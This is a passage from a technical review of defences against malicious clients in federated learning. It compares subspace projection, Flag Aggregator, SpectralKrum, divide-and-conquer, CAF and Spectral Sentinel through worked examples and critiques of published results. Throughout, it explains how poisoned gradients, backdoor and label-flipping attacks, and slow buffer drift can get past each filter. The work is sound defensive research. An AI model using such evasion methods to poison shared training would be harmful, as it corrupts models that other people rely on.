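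With a rank of one, the best trimmed line fits the eight clients that have the first two classes and one client that has the third. Every point on this line has a third coordinate of 1/9, so the average of the projected gradients does too. The third class's share falls from 27% to 11%, even though the server discards no clients.

If the rank is too high, the projection preserves the honest gradients but filters out less of the malicious ones. In the original seven-client example, all seven gradients lie in one plane, so a server that keeps two directions may leave the false gradients unchanged. It could then detect the attackers only by finding that their gradients match no mixture of the two classes.

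Identical data is the extreme case, with a true dimension of zero. Bao and He's condition covers this case only with c = 1, which treats all the data as a single class.

### Why a visible gap is not enough

A server might try to check the condition by looking for a gap in the singular values of the gradients it receives. In the example with two equally good lines, the five gradients on the honest line have singular values of 1.55 and 0. The five on the false line have 11.06 and 0. Both sets have a perfect gap after the first singular value, and the attackers' gap is about seven times larger. (A filter that cuts the leading direction needs the opposite separation, with attackers varying more than honest clients.)

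Adding a gradient to a set can't reduce the total squared distance from the mean along any direction, so it can't lower any singular value. The singular values of all received gradients are therefore upper limits for those of the honest gradients. If the (c − 1)-th singular value is small compared with the noise, the honest gradients don't determine the subspace well. A large value is inconclusive, because the spread may come from attackers.

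The server could in principle obtain a true certificate by computing the (c − 1)-th singular value for every group of n − 2f received gradients and taking the smallest. The honest groups are among those it checks, so their smallest value can't be lower than this. For the original seven clients, there are 35 groups of three and the smallest value is 0.5, which is the correct σ. With noisy gradients, the server would also have to subtract the largest plausible noise, as Weyl's inequality allows.

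For the MNIST experiment, however, there are about 3 × 10²⁸ groups. Attackers could also make the check fail even when the honest clients satisfy the condition. If both attackers in the seven-client example copied the honest client at (0.5, 0.5, 0), three gradients would coincide and the smallest value would be zero.

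## Can the subspace be found without clean data on the server?

In principle, the server can find the subspace from the clients' gradients alone if the honest clients' data meet the singular-value condition and their noise is small. It would do this by searching exhaustively for the lowest trimmed loss. That search is feasible only with a handful of clients, so a larger system without trusted examples needs some other assumption in their place.

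Several methods try to find the subspace without clean data on the server. Flag Aggregator uses the angles between gradients, Kim's method uses each gradient's near neighbours, Subspace-Median relies on the clients having similar data, and SpectralKrum uses the updates from earlier rounds.

### Scoring gradients by their angle

Flag Aggregator, the method of Almasi and colleagues, gives each client a score called its value:

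vᵢ = ‖Yᵀgᵢ‖² / ‖gᵢ‖².

The columns of Y are m perpendicular unit vectors that span a candidate subspace. This subspace passes through the origin, because the method doesn't centre the gradients. The value is the share of a gradient's squared length that the subspace explains, so it is one for a gradient inside the subspace and zero for a perpendicular one. The method looks for the subspace that minimizes

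√(1 − v₁) + … + √(1 − vₙ),

where each term is the sine of the angle between a gradient and the subspace.

The sum comes from a statistical model in which the values follow a Beta distribution weighted toward one. The exact log-likelihood contains log(1 − vᵢ), and Almasi and colleagues replace the logarithm with a square root to reduce the computation needed for optimization. The square root also keeps each term between zero and one, whereas the exact likelihood is infinite for any subspace that contains even one gradient.

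In each round, the server does the following:

1. It starts from some subspace, possibly a random one, and computes the sine sᵢ for every client.
2. It scales all gradients to unit length, gives each the weight 1/sᵢ, and refits the subspace with an SVD. The weight turns the squared sine that an SVD minimizes back into a plain sine.
3. It repeats these steps until the subspace stops changing, or at most five times.
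4. It projects all n gradients onto the subspace, at their original lengths, and averages them.

The server needs neither trusted examples nor an estimate of f. Distant attackers also lose their advantage in the fit, because a gradient adds at most one to the sum however long it is. In the seven-client example, the five honest gradients lie in a horizontal plane through the origin, and both attackers send (0.5, 0.5, 10). If the server fits two dimensions, the sums are:

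| Plane | Honest clients | Attackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, through the honest gradients | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Vertical, through the attackers and the honest midpoint | 2.31 | 0 | 2.31 |

The honest plane wins, and would still win if the attackers sent a third coordinate of 1,000. With ordinary distances instead of sines, the vertical plane would win, as the vertical line did. The margin is small, though, and a third attacker would raise the honest plane's total to 2.99.

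The refits may also miss the better plane. If the server starts from an SVD of the unit-length gradients, it gets the vertical plane. The attackers and the honest client at the midpoint then have sines of zero, which give them enormous weights, so every later refit returns the same plane. Almasi and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal subspace, and the vertical plane is one. They leave a guarantee of robustness to future work.

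### How many dimensions to keep

Almasi and colleagues set m to ⌈(n + 1)/2⌉, which is 8 for 15 clients. This value doesn't depend on the classes or on how many attackers there might be. For the seven clients, m is 4, but their gradients, including the false ones, span only three dimensions. The subspace would therefore contain all the gradients, and the projection would leave the corrupted average of (0.5, 0.5, 2.86) unchanged.

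The rank can also be too low. With ten classes, the expected gradients of clients with skewed data can span ten dimensions when the server doesn't centre them, so an eight-dimensional subspace would lose some of the differences between honest clients.

The experiments don't test this, because each client drew random samples from a common training set. In the main experiments, 15 clients trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, and up to three of them sent vectors with random entries between 0 and 1. Almasi and colleagues report accuracy about 20% better than existing robust rules, including Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median. Their method also did best when three network links each lost 10% of their packets. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached the highest accuracy with one or two attackers. With up to three attackers, it took about half as many iterations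 as the other rules.

### Nothing in the formula limits length

If a client multiplies its gradient by 1,000, the gradient's value stays the same, but its contribution to the average grows a thousandfold. The false gradient (50, −49, 0) lies in the honest plane of the example and has the maximum value of one. BOBA would reject it because its class proportions are impossible, but Flag Aggregator doesn't check them.

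One of the reported experiments is hard to reconcile with the formula for this reason. Three of 15 clients sent their gradients with the sign reversed and ten times the length. If honest gradients have the expected value μ, the average of all 15 is

(12μ − 3 · 10μ) / 15 = −1.2μ.

Averaging the projections is the same as projecting this average, and a projection cannot turn a vector by more than 90 degrees, so the expected update would point uphill or be zero whatever subspace the server chose. Yet Almasi and colleagues report that their method outperformed all the alternatives in this test. The software presumably limits the gradients' lengths in a way the published formula omits. For instance, if it averaged gradients of equal length, the result would be (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6 times μ's direction, which points the right way.

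Clipping is the usual way to impose such a limit. The server shortens any gradient longer than some cap C, so f attackers contribute at most fC/n to the average. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) observes that much of the practical success of robust training has depended on clipping, but that a fixed cap helps against some attacks and can be useless or even harmful in other cases.

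### Judging a gradient by its neighbours

*Robust Combination of Distributed Gradients Under Adversarial Perturbations* (Kim, 2022) embeds the clients' gradients in a manifold. Kim's 2024 method measures how anomalous a gradient is by accumulating random projections within the subspace defined by its nearest neighbours. Kim reports consistent improvements over state-of-the-art robust rules.

Local pieces can follow a curve that a single flat subspace would miss. For example, two local training steps produce client updates that lie on a parabola. No single line fits all of these updates, but a short line through two nearby updates passes close to the one between them.

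Neighbour-based filtering assumes that honest gradients have honest neighbours. This is reasonable when there are many clients whose data mixtures vary gradually, but less so when only one hospital has data on a rare disease, because its gradient may be far from all the others. Colluding attackers could also serve as one another's neighbours. If a method uses five neighbours, six attackers who send nearly the same vector each have enough neighbours to look normal. A global fit like BOBA's is harder for attackers to satisfy, because the subspace has to fit n − f gradients at once.

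### Taking the median of subspaces

Subspace-Median, the algorithm of Singh and Vaswani, asks each client for a whole subspace instead of a single vector. Each client computes the top r singular directions of its own data matrix and sends them to the server, which combines them as follows:

1. It makes each client's directions perpendicular and of unit length, in case an attacker sent something else.
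2. It turns each set of directions U into the projection matrix UUᵀ.
3. It computes the geometric median of these matrices, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all of them.
4. It returns the subspace of the client whose matrix is closest to that median.

The projection matrices are necessary because a subspace has many bases. U and −U span the same subspace but are 2√r apart as matrices, so a median of the raw directions would be meaningless. Projection matrices also prevent attackers from sending something arbitrarily large, since any false subspace's matrix is at most √(2r) from the honest ones.

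The guarantee depends on Δ, the gap after the r-th singular value of the matrix that all honest clients are trying to estimate. If each honest client's own estimate is very likely to be within

εΔ / (92√r)

of that matrix, the server's subspace is within ε of the true one, apart from a fixed probability of failure that comes from approximating the median. For nine dimensions and ε = 0.1, each client's error must be below about Δ/2,800. In d dimensions, this takes a number of samples per client that grows as dr/ε². The more obvious approach, taking the median of the clients' covariance matrices, needs a number that grows as d²/ε².

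This result covers principal component analysis on data split among clients, not gradient filtering. Singh and Vaswani also use the algorithm to initialize a method for recovering a low-rank matrix from compressed measurements. Where they use gradient descent, they combine the gradients with a geometric median, without a subspace filter.

The guarantee would be hard to extend to label skew because it requires every honest client to estimate the same subspace. Singh and Vaswani note that, without extra assumptions, the clients' data must be identically distributed or nearly so. If a client with only cat photographs ran an SVD on the gradients of its individual photographs, the resulting subspace would capture how cats differ from one another. The direction from the cat gradient to the dog gradient might not appear in that subspace, or in the subspace of a client with only dog photographs.

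Storing the projection matrices in full may also be impractical. For the MNIST network with 200,000 parameters, each matrix would have 40 billion entries, which take up 160 GB in single precision.

### Learning the subspace from earlier rounds

SpectralKrum, which Tripathi and colleagues published in December 2025, takes its subspace from the server's own history. With the default settings, a round works like this:

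1. The server keeps a buffer of the last 50 aggregated updates. It subtracts their mean and discards the 10% with the greatest remaining length and the 10% with the least.
2. It fits a subspace to the rest by principal component analysis, with a target of 50 dimensions.
3. It computes the residuals of the updates in the buffer and sets the threshold at their 98th percentile.
4. It projects the clients' new updates onto the subspace and applies Krum's selection rule there, keeping the n − f − 2 updates that are closest to their neighbours.
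5. It drops any of these whose residual exceeds the threshold. If none is left, it keeps the one with the smallest residual.
6. It averages the remaining updates in their original form, without projecting them, and adds the result to the buffer in place of the oldest entry.

During the first three rounds, when there is too little history, the server uses a median instead.

The buffer should be cleaner than any one round's updates because a robust rule produced each entry. It should also contain the right directions if the server samples only a few clients in each round. The mix of classes then varies from round to round, and the aggregated updates move along the same directions that separate the clients. If every client took part in every round, the mix would be constant and the buffer would mostly reflect the course of training.

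Tripathi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-10. They divided the images among 100 clients at random but very unevenly, so that some clients had only a few classes, and sampled ten clients per round. The simplex argument applies to gradients at shared parameters, so it holds only approximately here, because each client made one or two passes over its data before sending an update.

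### What the results show

The main results are for two attackers. They give the mean accuracy over all rounds of training, in per cent, which is lower than the final accuracy because it includes the early rounds:

| Attack | SpectralKrum | Multi-Krum | DnC-PMF | Geometric median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| Sign-flipping | 49.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 26.4 |
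| Label-flipping | 39.0 | 50.4 | 50.5 | 57.1 | 27.3 |
| Min-max | 48.7 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 56.4 | 26.4 |
| Backdoor | 47.2 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 57.5 | 27.8 |
| Subspace-aware | 49.7 | 51.0 | 51.1 | 39.6 | 26.4 |
| Buffer drift | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.8 | 54.7 | 27.4 |
| Overall | 46.4 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 26.4 |

DnC-PMF is a version of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer rule. Label-flipping clients train on wrong labels, min-max attackers stay within the honest spread, and backdoor attackers teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger. The subspace-aware attack produces false updates that fit the learned subspace and have ordinary residuals. (The published overall figures differ slightly from the simple averages of the seven settings.)

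SpectralKrum came fifth of nine rules overall. Tripathi and colleagues don't present it as a universal solution, and they acknowledge that it has no advantage against label-flipping and min-max attacks. They also write that it "matches or exceeds" DnC-PMF and Multi-Krum under the subspace-aware and buffer-drift attacks, but their table supports this in only one of the four comparisons. Under the subspace-aware attack, SpectralKrum was 1.2 points behind Multi-Krum and 1.4 behind DnC-PMF. Under buffer drift, it tied with Multi-Krum and was 2.3 points behind DnC-PMF.

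SpectralKrum did beat the geometric median by ten points under the subspace-aware attack, but the subspace can't explain that lead, because Multi-Krum did slightly better without one. SpectralKrum is essentially Multi-Krum with a projection before the selection and a residual test after it, so comparing the two shows the effect of these additions. Multi-Krum was ahead in six of the seven settings and tied in the other. The additions also raised the server's computing time per round from 8 milliseconds to 1,312.

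The table gives no measure of variation between runs, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance, but the larger losses need an explanation. With no attackers, SpectralKrum was 7 points behind Multi-Krum and 13 behind the geometric median. It also did worse with no attackers than under five of the six attacks.

### A buffer too small for its subspace

One possible reason is that the default settings are inconsistent. The buffer has 50 entries, and removing 10% at each end leaves 40. Forty points span at most 39 dimensions around their mean, so they cannot define a 50-dimensional subspace.

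According to the text of the paper, the server uses the coordinate-wise median in any round where the target exceeds the available rank. Under the default settings this would happen in every round, so SpectralKrum would be the same as the coordinate-wise median. The results rule this out because the two methods scored differently. Under label-flipping, the median scored 47.7% and SpectralKrum 39.0%, while under the subspace-aware attack, the median scored 35.7% and SpectralKrum 49.7%.

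The paper's pseudocode falls back to Krum's selection on the full updates only when fewer than two entries survive the trimming. Tripathi and colleagues implemented the method with the software library scikit-learn, whose principal component analysis uses as many dimensions as are available if the user doesn't specify a number. The experiments may therefore have done the same, but the paper doesn't report the rank that the runs reached.

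Using every available dimension would undermine the residual test, because the residuals of the 40 entries would not reflect how much honest updates vary. The subspace would contain all 40 entries after the server subtracted their mean. SpectralKrum computes residuals without subtracting the mean, so all 40 residuals would equal the part of the mean that lies outside the subspace.

The 98th percentile of 50 numbers is almost exactly the second largest, so the threshold would almost certainly come from one of the ten entries that the server had set aside as extreme. A much smaller rank, such as ten, would avoid this problem because the other 40 entries would then have informative residuals. Tripathi and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing the rank automatically from gaps in the singular values.

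### A threshold based on averages

Even with a suitable rank, the residual test compares two different kinds of update. Each buffer entry averages several clients' updates, but the server applies the threshold to individual clients' updates, which are noisier.

With ten clients and f = 2, Krum's rule keeps six updates. Suppose that each honest update has independent noise of length s, almost all of it outside the subspace. This is realistic, since 39 of 10,000 dimensions would contain only about 0.4% of the squared length of noise with no preferred direction. The average of six updates then has noise of length

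s / √6 ≈ 0.41s.

If all the buffer's entries are such averages, the threshold will be close to 0.41s, because the lengths of random vectors vary little in so many dimensions. A typical honest update has a residual of about s, so it fails the test. Label skew makes the mismatch worse, since averaging also cancels some of the differences between clients that the subspace doesn't capture.

When every candidate fails the test, the server keeps only the update with the smallest residual. It then follows a single client, much as Krum does, which can work badly on skewed data, where Krum reaches only 26.8% accuracy without attackers. The problem partly corrects itself because a single client's update enters the buffer with a larger residual and raises the threshold for later rounds. This could explain why SpectralKrum's accuracy without attackers falls between those of Krum and Multi-Krum, but confirming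 it would require knowing how many updates passed the test, which the paper doesn't report.

The server could set a fairer threshold by using the residuals of individual updates from earlier rounds, or by multiplying the existing threshold by the square root of the number of updates in each average. Either change would admit more honest clients but also let attackers send updates with larger residuals. Raising the percentile would have the same effect, although Tripathi and colleagues write that a higher percentile makes the filter stricter.

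### Slow drift

A subspace learned from past updates can be corrupted by malicious updates that passed the filter. After 50 rounds, every update in the buffer is one that the server's own filter approved. If attackers influence each of these updates a little, they can turn the subspace gradually while every malicious update looks normal for its round. If the subspace turned by two degrees each time the buffer was completely replaced, it would be perpendicular to its original orientation after 2,250 rounds.

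Trimming the buffer offers little protection against a slow drift, because it removes only entries of unusual length and a slow drift produces entries of ordinary length. BOBA avoids this weakness by computing new server gradients in every round, so an error in one round's subspace affects the next only through the model's parameters.

The server can't freeze the subspace either, because the class gradients change as the model learns. A longer buffer slows the attackers, but it also makes the subspace lag further behind the honest clients, whose updates then have larger residuals. Tripathi and colleagues chose a buffer of 50 rounds as a compromise between stability and adaptation.

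In their buffer-drift test, SpectralKrum scored 47.5%, higher than its score without attackers, so this version of the attack did no visible damage. They note that none of their attackers adapted to the server during training, and that an attacker who tracked the subspace in real time might be more effective.

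## When should the leading singular directions be cut instead of kept?

If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, their expected gradients are the same, so a subspace filter has no systematic differences between honest clients to preserve. A direction in which the clients differ strongly is then either noise or an attack, and the server can remove the clients whose gradients stand out along it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr based their divide-and-conquer (DnC) rule on this reasoning, which they took from earlier spectral filters in robust statistics.

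### Divide-and-conquer

In each round, the server does the following:

1. It picks b of the d coordinates at random and looks only at those.
2. It subtracts the mean m from the shortened gradients and finds their first singular direction, u₁.
3. It gives each client the score ⟨gᵢ − m, u₁⟩².
4. It drops the f clients with the highest scores, or some chosen multiple of f.
5. It can repeat these steps with new random coordinates.
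6. It averages the full gradients of the clients that survived every repetition.

For the datasets with identically distributed clients, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sampled b = 10,000 coordinates, dropped exactly f clients and made a single pass. In a model with a million parameters, one pass covers 1% of the coordinates. It would usually miss a false gradient that is extreme in only one coordinate, which is a known way to evade distance-based rules. More passes would make detection more likely, but each one can also remove more honest clients.

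### How far apart the two groups must be

Let β be the fraction of malicious gradients, D the distance between the malicious and honest means, and τ² an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. Mixing the two groups adds β(1 − β)D² to the variance along the line between their means. If D is large enough, this extra variance turns u₁ towards that line, and the scores then reflect which group a gradient belongs to.

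Shejwalkar and Houmansadr state that

D² ≥ 6τ²/β

is sufficient. By this they mean that some cutoff exists such that less than a fraction β of the honest gradients lie beyond it along u₁, and less than a fraction β of the malicious ones lie within it. With 20% attackers, D would have to be at least 5.5τ.

The constant 6 is too small for that many attackers. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and 100 clients, 80 of them honest. If 20 honest clients send −3 and 60 send 1, their mean is 0 and their variance is 3. If five attackers send 6.5 and 15 send 10.5, their mean is 9.5 and their variance is also 3. D² is then 90.25, just above the required 90. But the mean of all 100 gradients is 1.9, so the honest clients at −3 are 4.9 away from it, while the attackers at 6.5 are only 4.6 away. Any cutoff on this distance therefore misclassifies at least a quarter of the honest clients or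 at least a quarter of the attackers.

DnC would drop 15 attackers and five honest clients here, and the rest would average 0.59, still much better than the plain average of 1.9. The published proof doesn't fully account for the attackers moving the mean from which the server measures the scores, but a larger constant fixes the proof.

### Results on identical and skewed data

In the main tests, 20% of the clients were malicious and knew all the honest gradients. The table gives each rule's accuracy, in per cent, under the tested attack that reduced it most. The attacks tested on DnC included one designed against it.

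| Dataset and model | Best earlier rule | DnC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 30.8 (Multi-Krum) | 61.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 42.9 (Multi-Krum) | 69.2 |
| Purchase, fully connected network | 88.3 (adaptive federated averaging) | 90.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 94.0 (adaptive federated averaging) | 94.3 |

Purchase is a dataset of shopping records. Adaptive federated averaging drops gradients that point in an unusual direction. DnC's advantage is very large on CIFAR-10 and small on the two easier tasks. When malicious gradients got past DnC, their mean was usually close to that of the honest gradients, so they did little harm.

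The clients in all four tests had identically distributed data. On FEMNIST, a dataset of characters sorted by writer, DnC reached 86.6% without attackers but only 7.3% under an attack that kept the false gradients close to the honest ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest gradients on FEMNIST don't point in a single direction, and call this a limitation of DnC. Against attackers who couldn't see the honest gradients, DnC kept at least 73.9%, while each earlier rule fell to 62% or lower under at least one attack.

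Resampling, which mixes several clients' gradients before filtering so that they are more alike, made DnC much worse. Against the attackers with less knowledge, the accuracy loss rose from 9–13 points to 43–79 points, because mixing spreads each malicious gradient over several of the filter's inputs.

### Filtering until no direction stands out

DnC filters once, whether or not the leading direction looks unusual, while the statistical methods it is based on check for this first and repeat as necessary. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why these methods use directions instead of distances.

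Suppose a gradient has a million coordinates, each with independent noise of variance one. A typical honest gradient is then about 1,000 away from the true mean. If 10% of the clients all send the same vector, also 1,000 away, their distance doesn't look unusual, but together they move the average by 100. They do stand out in the covariance matrix. With enough honest gradients to estimate the variances accurately, the variance in the attackers' direction is about 90,000, compared with about one in other directions.

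The argument is general. If a fraction β of the points moves the mean by s, those points must be s/β away on average in the direction of the shift. They therefore contribute at least

β · (s/β)² = s²/β

to the variance in that direction. So if the variance is small in every direction, the mean can't have moved far, and the server doesn't need to identify the attackers at all.

The filter in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) applies this test by computing the covariance matrix and returning the ordinary mean if no eigenvalue is too large. Otherwise it removes points far out along the top eigenvector and starts again. Each eigenvalue is the square of a singular value of the centred gradient matrix, divided by the number of gradients. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), one of the papers on which DnC draws, uses the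 same filter for other distributions with thin tails.

A filter can't avoid removing some honest points, but it can remove more malicious points than honest ones. In one version that Diakonikolas and Kane describe, the filter sets the scores of all but the most extreme points to zero, then removes each point with probability proportional to its score. If the malicious points account for at least half of the total score, the filter removes at least as many malicious points as honest ones on average.

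If the honest distribution has variance at most τ² in every direction, these methods estimate its mean with an error of at most a constant times τ√β. In general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound doesn't include the number of parameters, d, whereas the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can both be off by an amount proportional to β√d, even for Gaussian data.

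### How the dimension returns

For the guarantee to hold, the server needs roughly d/β gradients, where d is the dimension. For the 200,000-parameter MNIST network with 15 attackers among 115 clients, that means about 1.5 million clients. With far fewer clients than parameters, there are too few gradients to average out the sampling noise, which alone produces large eigenvalues.

Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, work out what a filter of this kind can promise in federated learning. Their limit on the largest eigenvalue of the honest covariance has two terms:

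- The noise term includes the factor 1 + 4d/(3K), where K is the number of participating clients. For the MNIST example, this factor is about 2,300. It is pessimistic, because the proof allows for the possibility that all of a gradient's noise lies in one direction.
- The skew term is proportional to the square of the largest distance between a client's expected gradient and the global one.

The filter's error is proportional to the square root of this limit, so under label skew an error remains even without sampling noise.

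Most filters also need to know in advance how large an honest eigenvalue can be. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) removes this requirement with a covariance-bound agnostic filter, CAF, which needs only f. Every client starts with a weight of one. In each pass, the server computes the weighted mean and the top eigenvector, then reduces each client's weight in proportion to its score, so the client with the highest score loses all its weight. Once the total weight falls below n − 2f, the server returns the weighted mean from the pass with the smallest top eigenvalue.

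If λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of any n − f honest gradients, the squared distance between CAF's output and their mean is at most

[6f/(n − f)] · [1 + f/(n − 2f)]² · λ.

This holds for any number of clients, but λ includes both the noise and the label skew. When f is a small fraction of n, the error limit is proportional to the square root of f/n. BOBA's limit on the damage from attackers is proportional to f/n, which is a tenth of its square root when 1% of the clients are malicious.

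CAF can still do well on skewed data. Allouah and colleagues tested it with uneven class proportions and with noise added for privacy, using five attackers among 15 clients on MNIST and three among 13 on Fashion-MNIST. Under label-flipping, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on both datasets, nearly the same as training without attackers, while the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median reached little more than 50% at best. Under sign-flipping, CAF came close to 80%. Filters of this kind are weakest when malicious updates are designed to look like the normal variation between honest clients with different labels, and neither attack does this.

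### The seven clients again

In the seven-client example, five honest clients lie along a line between two class gradients and two attackers send (0.5, 0.5, h). Changing only the height h reverses DnC's verdict:

| | h = 10 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the leading direction | Attack | Honest differences in labels |
| First two singular values | 11.95 and 1.12 | 1.12 and 0.36 |
| Score of each attacker | 51 | 0 |
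| Scores of the honest clients | 8.2 each | 0.5, 0.125, 0, 0.125, 0.5 |
| Clients that DnC drops | Both attackers | The two honest clients with a single class |
| Average of the other five | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.12) |

At height 10, DnC's result is exactly right. At height 0.3, DnC keeps both attackers, and the error rises from 0.09 for the plain average to 0.12. DnC starts removing the attackers at a height of about 0.94, where their spread overtakes the honest spread. Attackers just below that height cause the largest error, about 0.37, compared with 0.27 for the plain average. Unlike the plain average, DnC therefore limits the damage this attack can do, but it increases the error from small attacks.

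CAF behaves similarly. At height 10, it removes both attackers in the first pass and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0). At height 0.3, it removes the two single-class clients first, then the next two honest clients, and returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). This outcome is consistent with CAF's guarantee, which allows an error of up to 1.29 here.

The honest clients in this example are symmetrical, so removing both ends of the line leaves the class balance unchanged. In a less balanced group, the filter can eliminate a class. Suppose four honest clients have only dog photographs, a fifth has only cats, there are no attackers and f is 1. The leading direction runs from dogs to cats, and the cat client scores 1.28 while the others each score 0.08. DnC and CAF both remove the cat client and return the pure dog gradient, so both fail the test of unbiasedness.

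A related rule makes the difference from BOBA especially clear. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, describe CAF as an efficient variant of smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). SMEA checks every set of n − f gradients and averages the one whose largest covariance eigenvalue is smallest. An exhaustive version of BOBA's first stage would check the same sets, but it ignores the first c − 1 singular values and minimizes the sum of the squares of the rest:

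| Set of five gradients | First squared singular value (SMEA) | Sum of the others (BOBA) |
|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 1.25 | 0 |
| Three middle honest and both attackers, h = 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Three middle honest and both attackers, h = 10 | 120 | 0.25 |

SMEA selects the honest set at height 10 and the set with both attackers at height 0.3. BOBA's criterion favours the honest set at both heights because it doesn't penalize clients for variation along one line.

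BOBA's criterion loses its advantage when the honest clients are alike. If all five have equal shares of the two classes, they all send (0.5, 0.5, 0). A vertical line through the attackers then fits all seven gradients perfectly, so without trusted examples the server has no basis for choosing the honest line instead. At height 10, DnC still scores the attackers 51 and the honest clients 8.2, so it removes both attackers. Cutting the leading direction works best when the clients' data is identical, which is also when the singular-value condition behind BOBA fails.

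### A random-matrix test for attacks

Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, proposes a test that would make cutting safe even on skewed data. It relies on the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of pure noise. If an n × d matrix has independent entries with mean zero and variance v, and n and d both grow in a fixed ratio, the nonzero eigenvalues of its covariance matrix fill the interval between

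v(1 − √(d/n))² and v(1 + √(d/n))².

Mishra claims that honest gradients follow this law "even under extreme Non-IID distributions", and that departures from it therefore reveal an attack. The server fits the law to the eigenvalues of the clients' gradients. It raises an alarm if the fit is poor or if more than f eigenvalues lie clearly above the upper end of the law's range. It then removes the clients it considers Byzantine and averages the rest, but the paper doesn't specify how it identifies the Byzantine clients.

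The claim doesn't follow from the stated assumptions. Mishra's theorem requires only that each coordinate has bounded variance, whereas the law needs the coordinates to be independent. If every client picked one random number and put it in all d coordinates, each coordinate would have bounded variance, but the covariance matrix would have a single nonzero eigenvalue.

Label skew creates the same kind of dependence and can produce up to c − 1 large eigenvalues, as it did in Bao and He's MNIST experiment. When there are many clients, a few large eigenvalues don't change the overall distribution much, so the rest of the spectrum might still resemble noise. But the second alarm depends specifically on the large eigenvalues, so label skew among honest clients could trigger it.

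The count in that alarm has another problem. Adding f gradients to a set can raise at most f eigenvalues above its previous maximum. If all the honest eigenvalues stayed within the interval, as Mishra assumes, f attackers could push at most f eigenvalues above it. The count can therefore exceed f only if honest gradients also contribute large eigenvalues.

The experiments also don't fit the law's assumption that the ratio of clients to parameters approaches a positive number. The three models had 25 million parameters with 50 clients, 22 million with 32, and 345 million with 64, or at least 500,000 parameters per client. With the first model, noise of variance one would give 50 nonzero eigenvalues between about 498,600 and 501,400. A client whose noise vector was 1% longer than the others' would produce an eigenvalue about 2% larger, well outside this range, so harmless differences in noise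 would look like attacks.

The published formula for the interval also uses n/d where the law has d/n. With n/d, the upper end for the same example is 1.003 instead of 501,400, and every nonzero eigenvalue would lie far above it. The software may compensate when it estimates the variance, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Mishra reports that Spectral Sentinel averaged 78.4% accuracy over 12 attacks on FEMNIST with 40% attackers among 50 clients, 15 points ahead of the best alternative. With 35% attackers, the language model GPT-2 Medium reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 24.3 under Spectral Sentinel and at least 52.8 under the other rules, compared with 21.1 without an attack. Coordinated attacks confined to a few directions in particular parts of a transformer lowered Spectral Sentinel's detection rate to 73.2%.

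Some of these figures are hard to accept as independent measurements. In the FEMNIST comparison, four rules average exactly 63.4%, another four 58.4%, and the last two 48.4%. Mishra also reports that detection becomes impossible for any method once the variance of the gradients times the squared fraction of attackers reaches 0.25. Multiplying the loss by ten would multiply that variance by 100 without making the attackers harder to detect, so the limit cannot be a fixed number. The results are therefore weak evidence that honest gradients follow the law under label skew.

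### What a server could check

The scores from a single round may not be enough to tell whether the leading direction comes from attackers or from differences in labels. If two honest clients have only cat photographs and five have only dogs, the cat clients score 1.02 and the dog clients 0.16. With attackers at height 10, the scores were 51 and 8.2. The ratio is 6.25 in both cases because it depends only on the group sizes, two and five. Both cases also have one large singular value, so counting large singular values doesn't distinguish them either.

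A server can first check whether it needs to cut anything. If the largest eigenvalue is no greater than the expected noise, the variance argument above guarantees that attackers have moved the average only slightly, so the server can use the plain average. A larger eigenvalue means that something besides noise is present, which could be skew or an attack. Larger batches don't remove skew, because doubling the batch size halves the sampling variance but leaves label differences unchanged.

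Trusted examples of each class can help the server decide whether to cut the leading singular direction. The server computes the class gradients from these examples and measures the angle between the direction and the subspace through the gradients. In the seven-client example, the angle is zero at height 0.3, where the direction reflects honest label differences, and 90 degrees at height 10. Differences in style between honest clients can also produce a direction outside the subspace, so such a direction doesn't prove an attack. Attackers can also stay inside the subspace. Those at (5, −4, 0), for example, lie on the honest line, and the server needs the test of class proportions in BOBA's second stage to catch them.

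The server can also measure how leaving a client out changes the model's loss on trusted examples. Removing the only client with cat images should make the model worse at recognizing cats. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested an earlier defence that compares the loss and error with and without each client. Their strongest attack reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.8% to 10.5%, about the level of random guessing, so this check isn't reliable on its own.

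Without trusted examples, the server's operator must rely on knowing how the clients got their data. In a computing cluster, the operator can shuffle the examples before distributing them, which rules out large label differences between clients and makes it safe to cut a strong leading direction. Phones and hospitals collect their own data, so the operator can't rule out such differences there.

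## How does projection compare with Krum and other distance-based rules?

A server with no trusted examples can still measure how far apart the clients' gradients are. Krum, its extensions Multi-Krum and Bulyan, and the medians use only the received gradients, without fitting a subspace.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues define Krum by a score. For each client i, the server finds the n − f − 2 gradients closest to gᵢ and adds up their squared distances from it:

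s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest gradients gⱼ.

The server uses the gradient with the smallest score as the update and ignores the others. The rule requires 2f + 2 < n, so seven clients can include two attackers.

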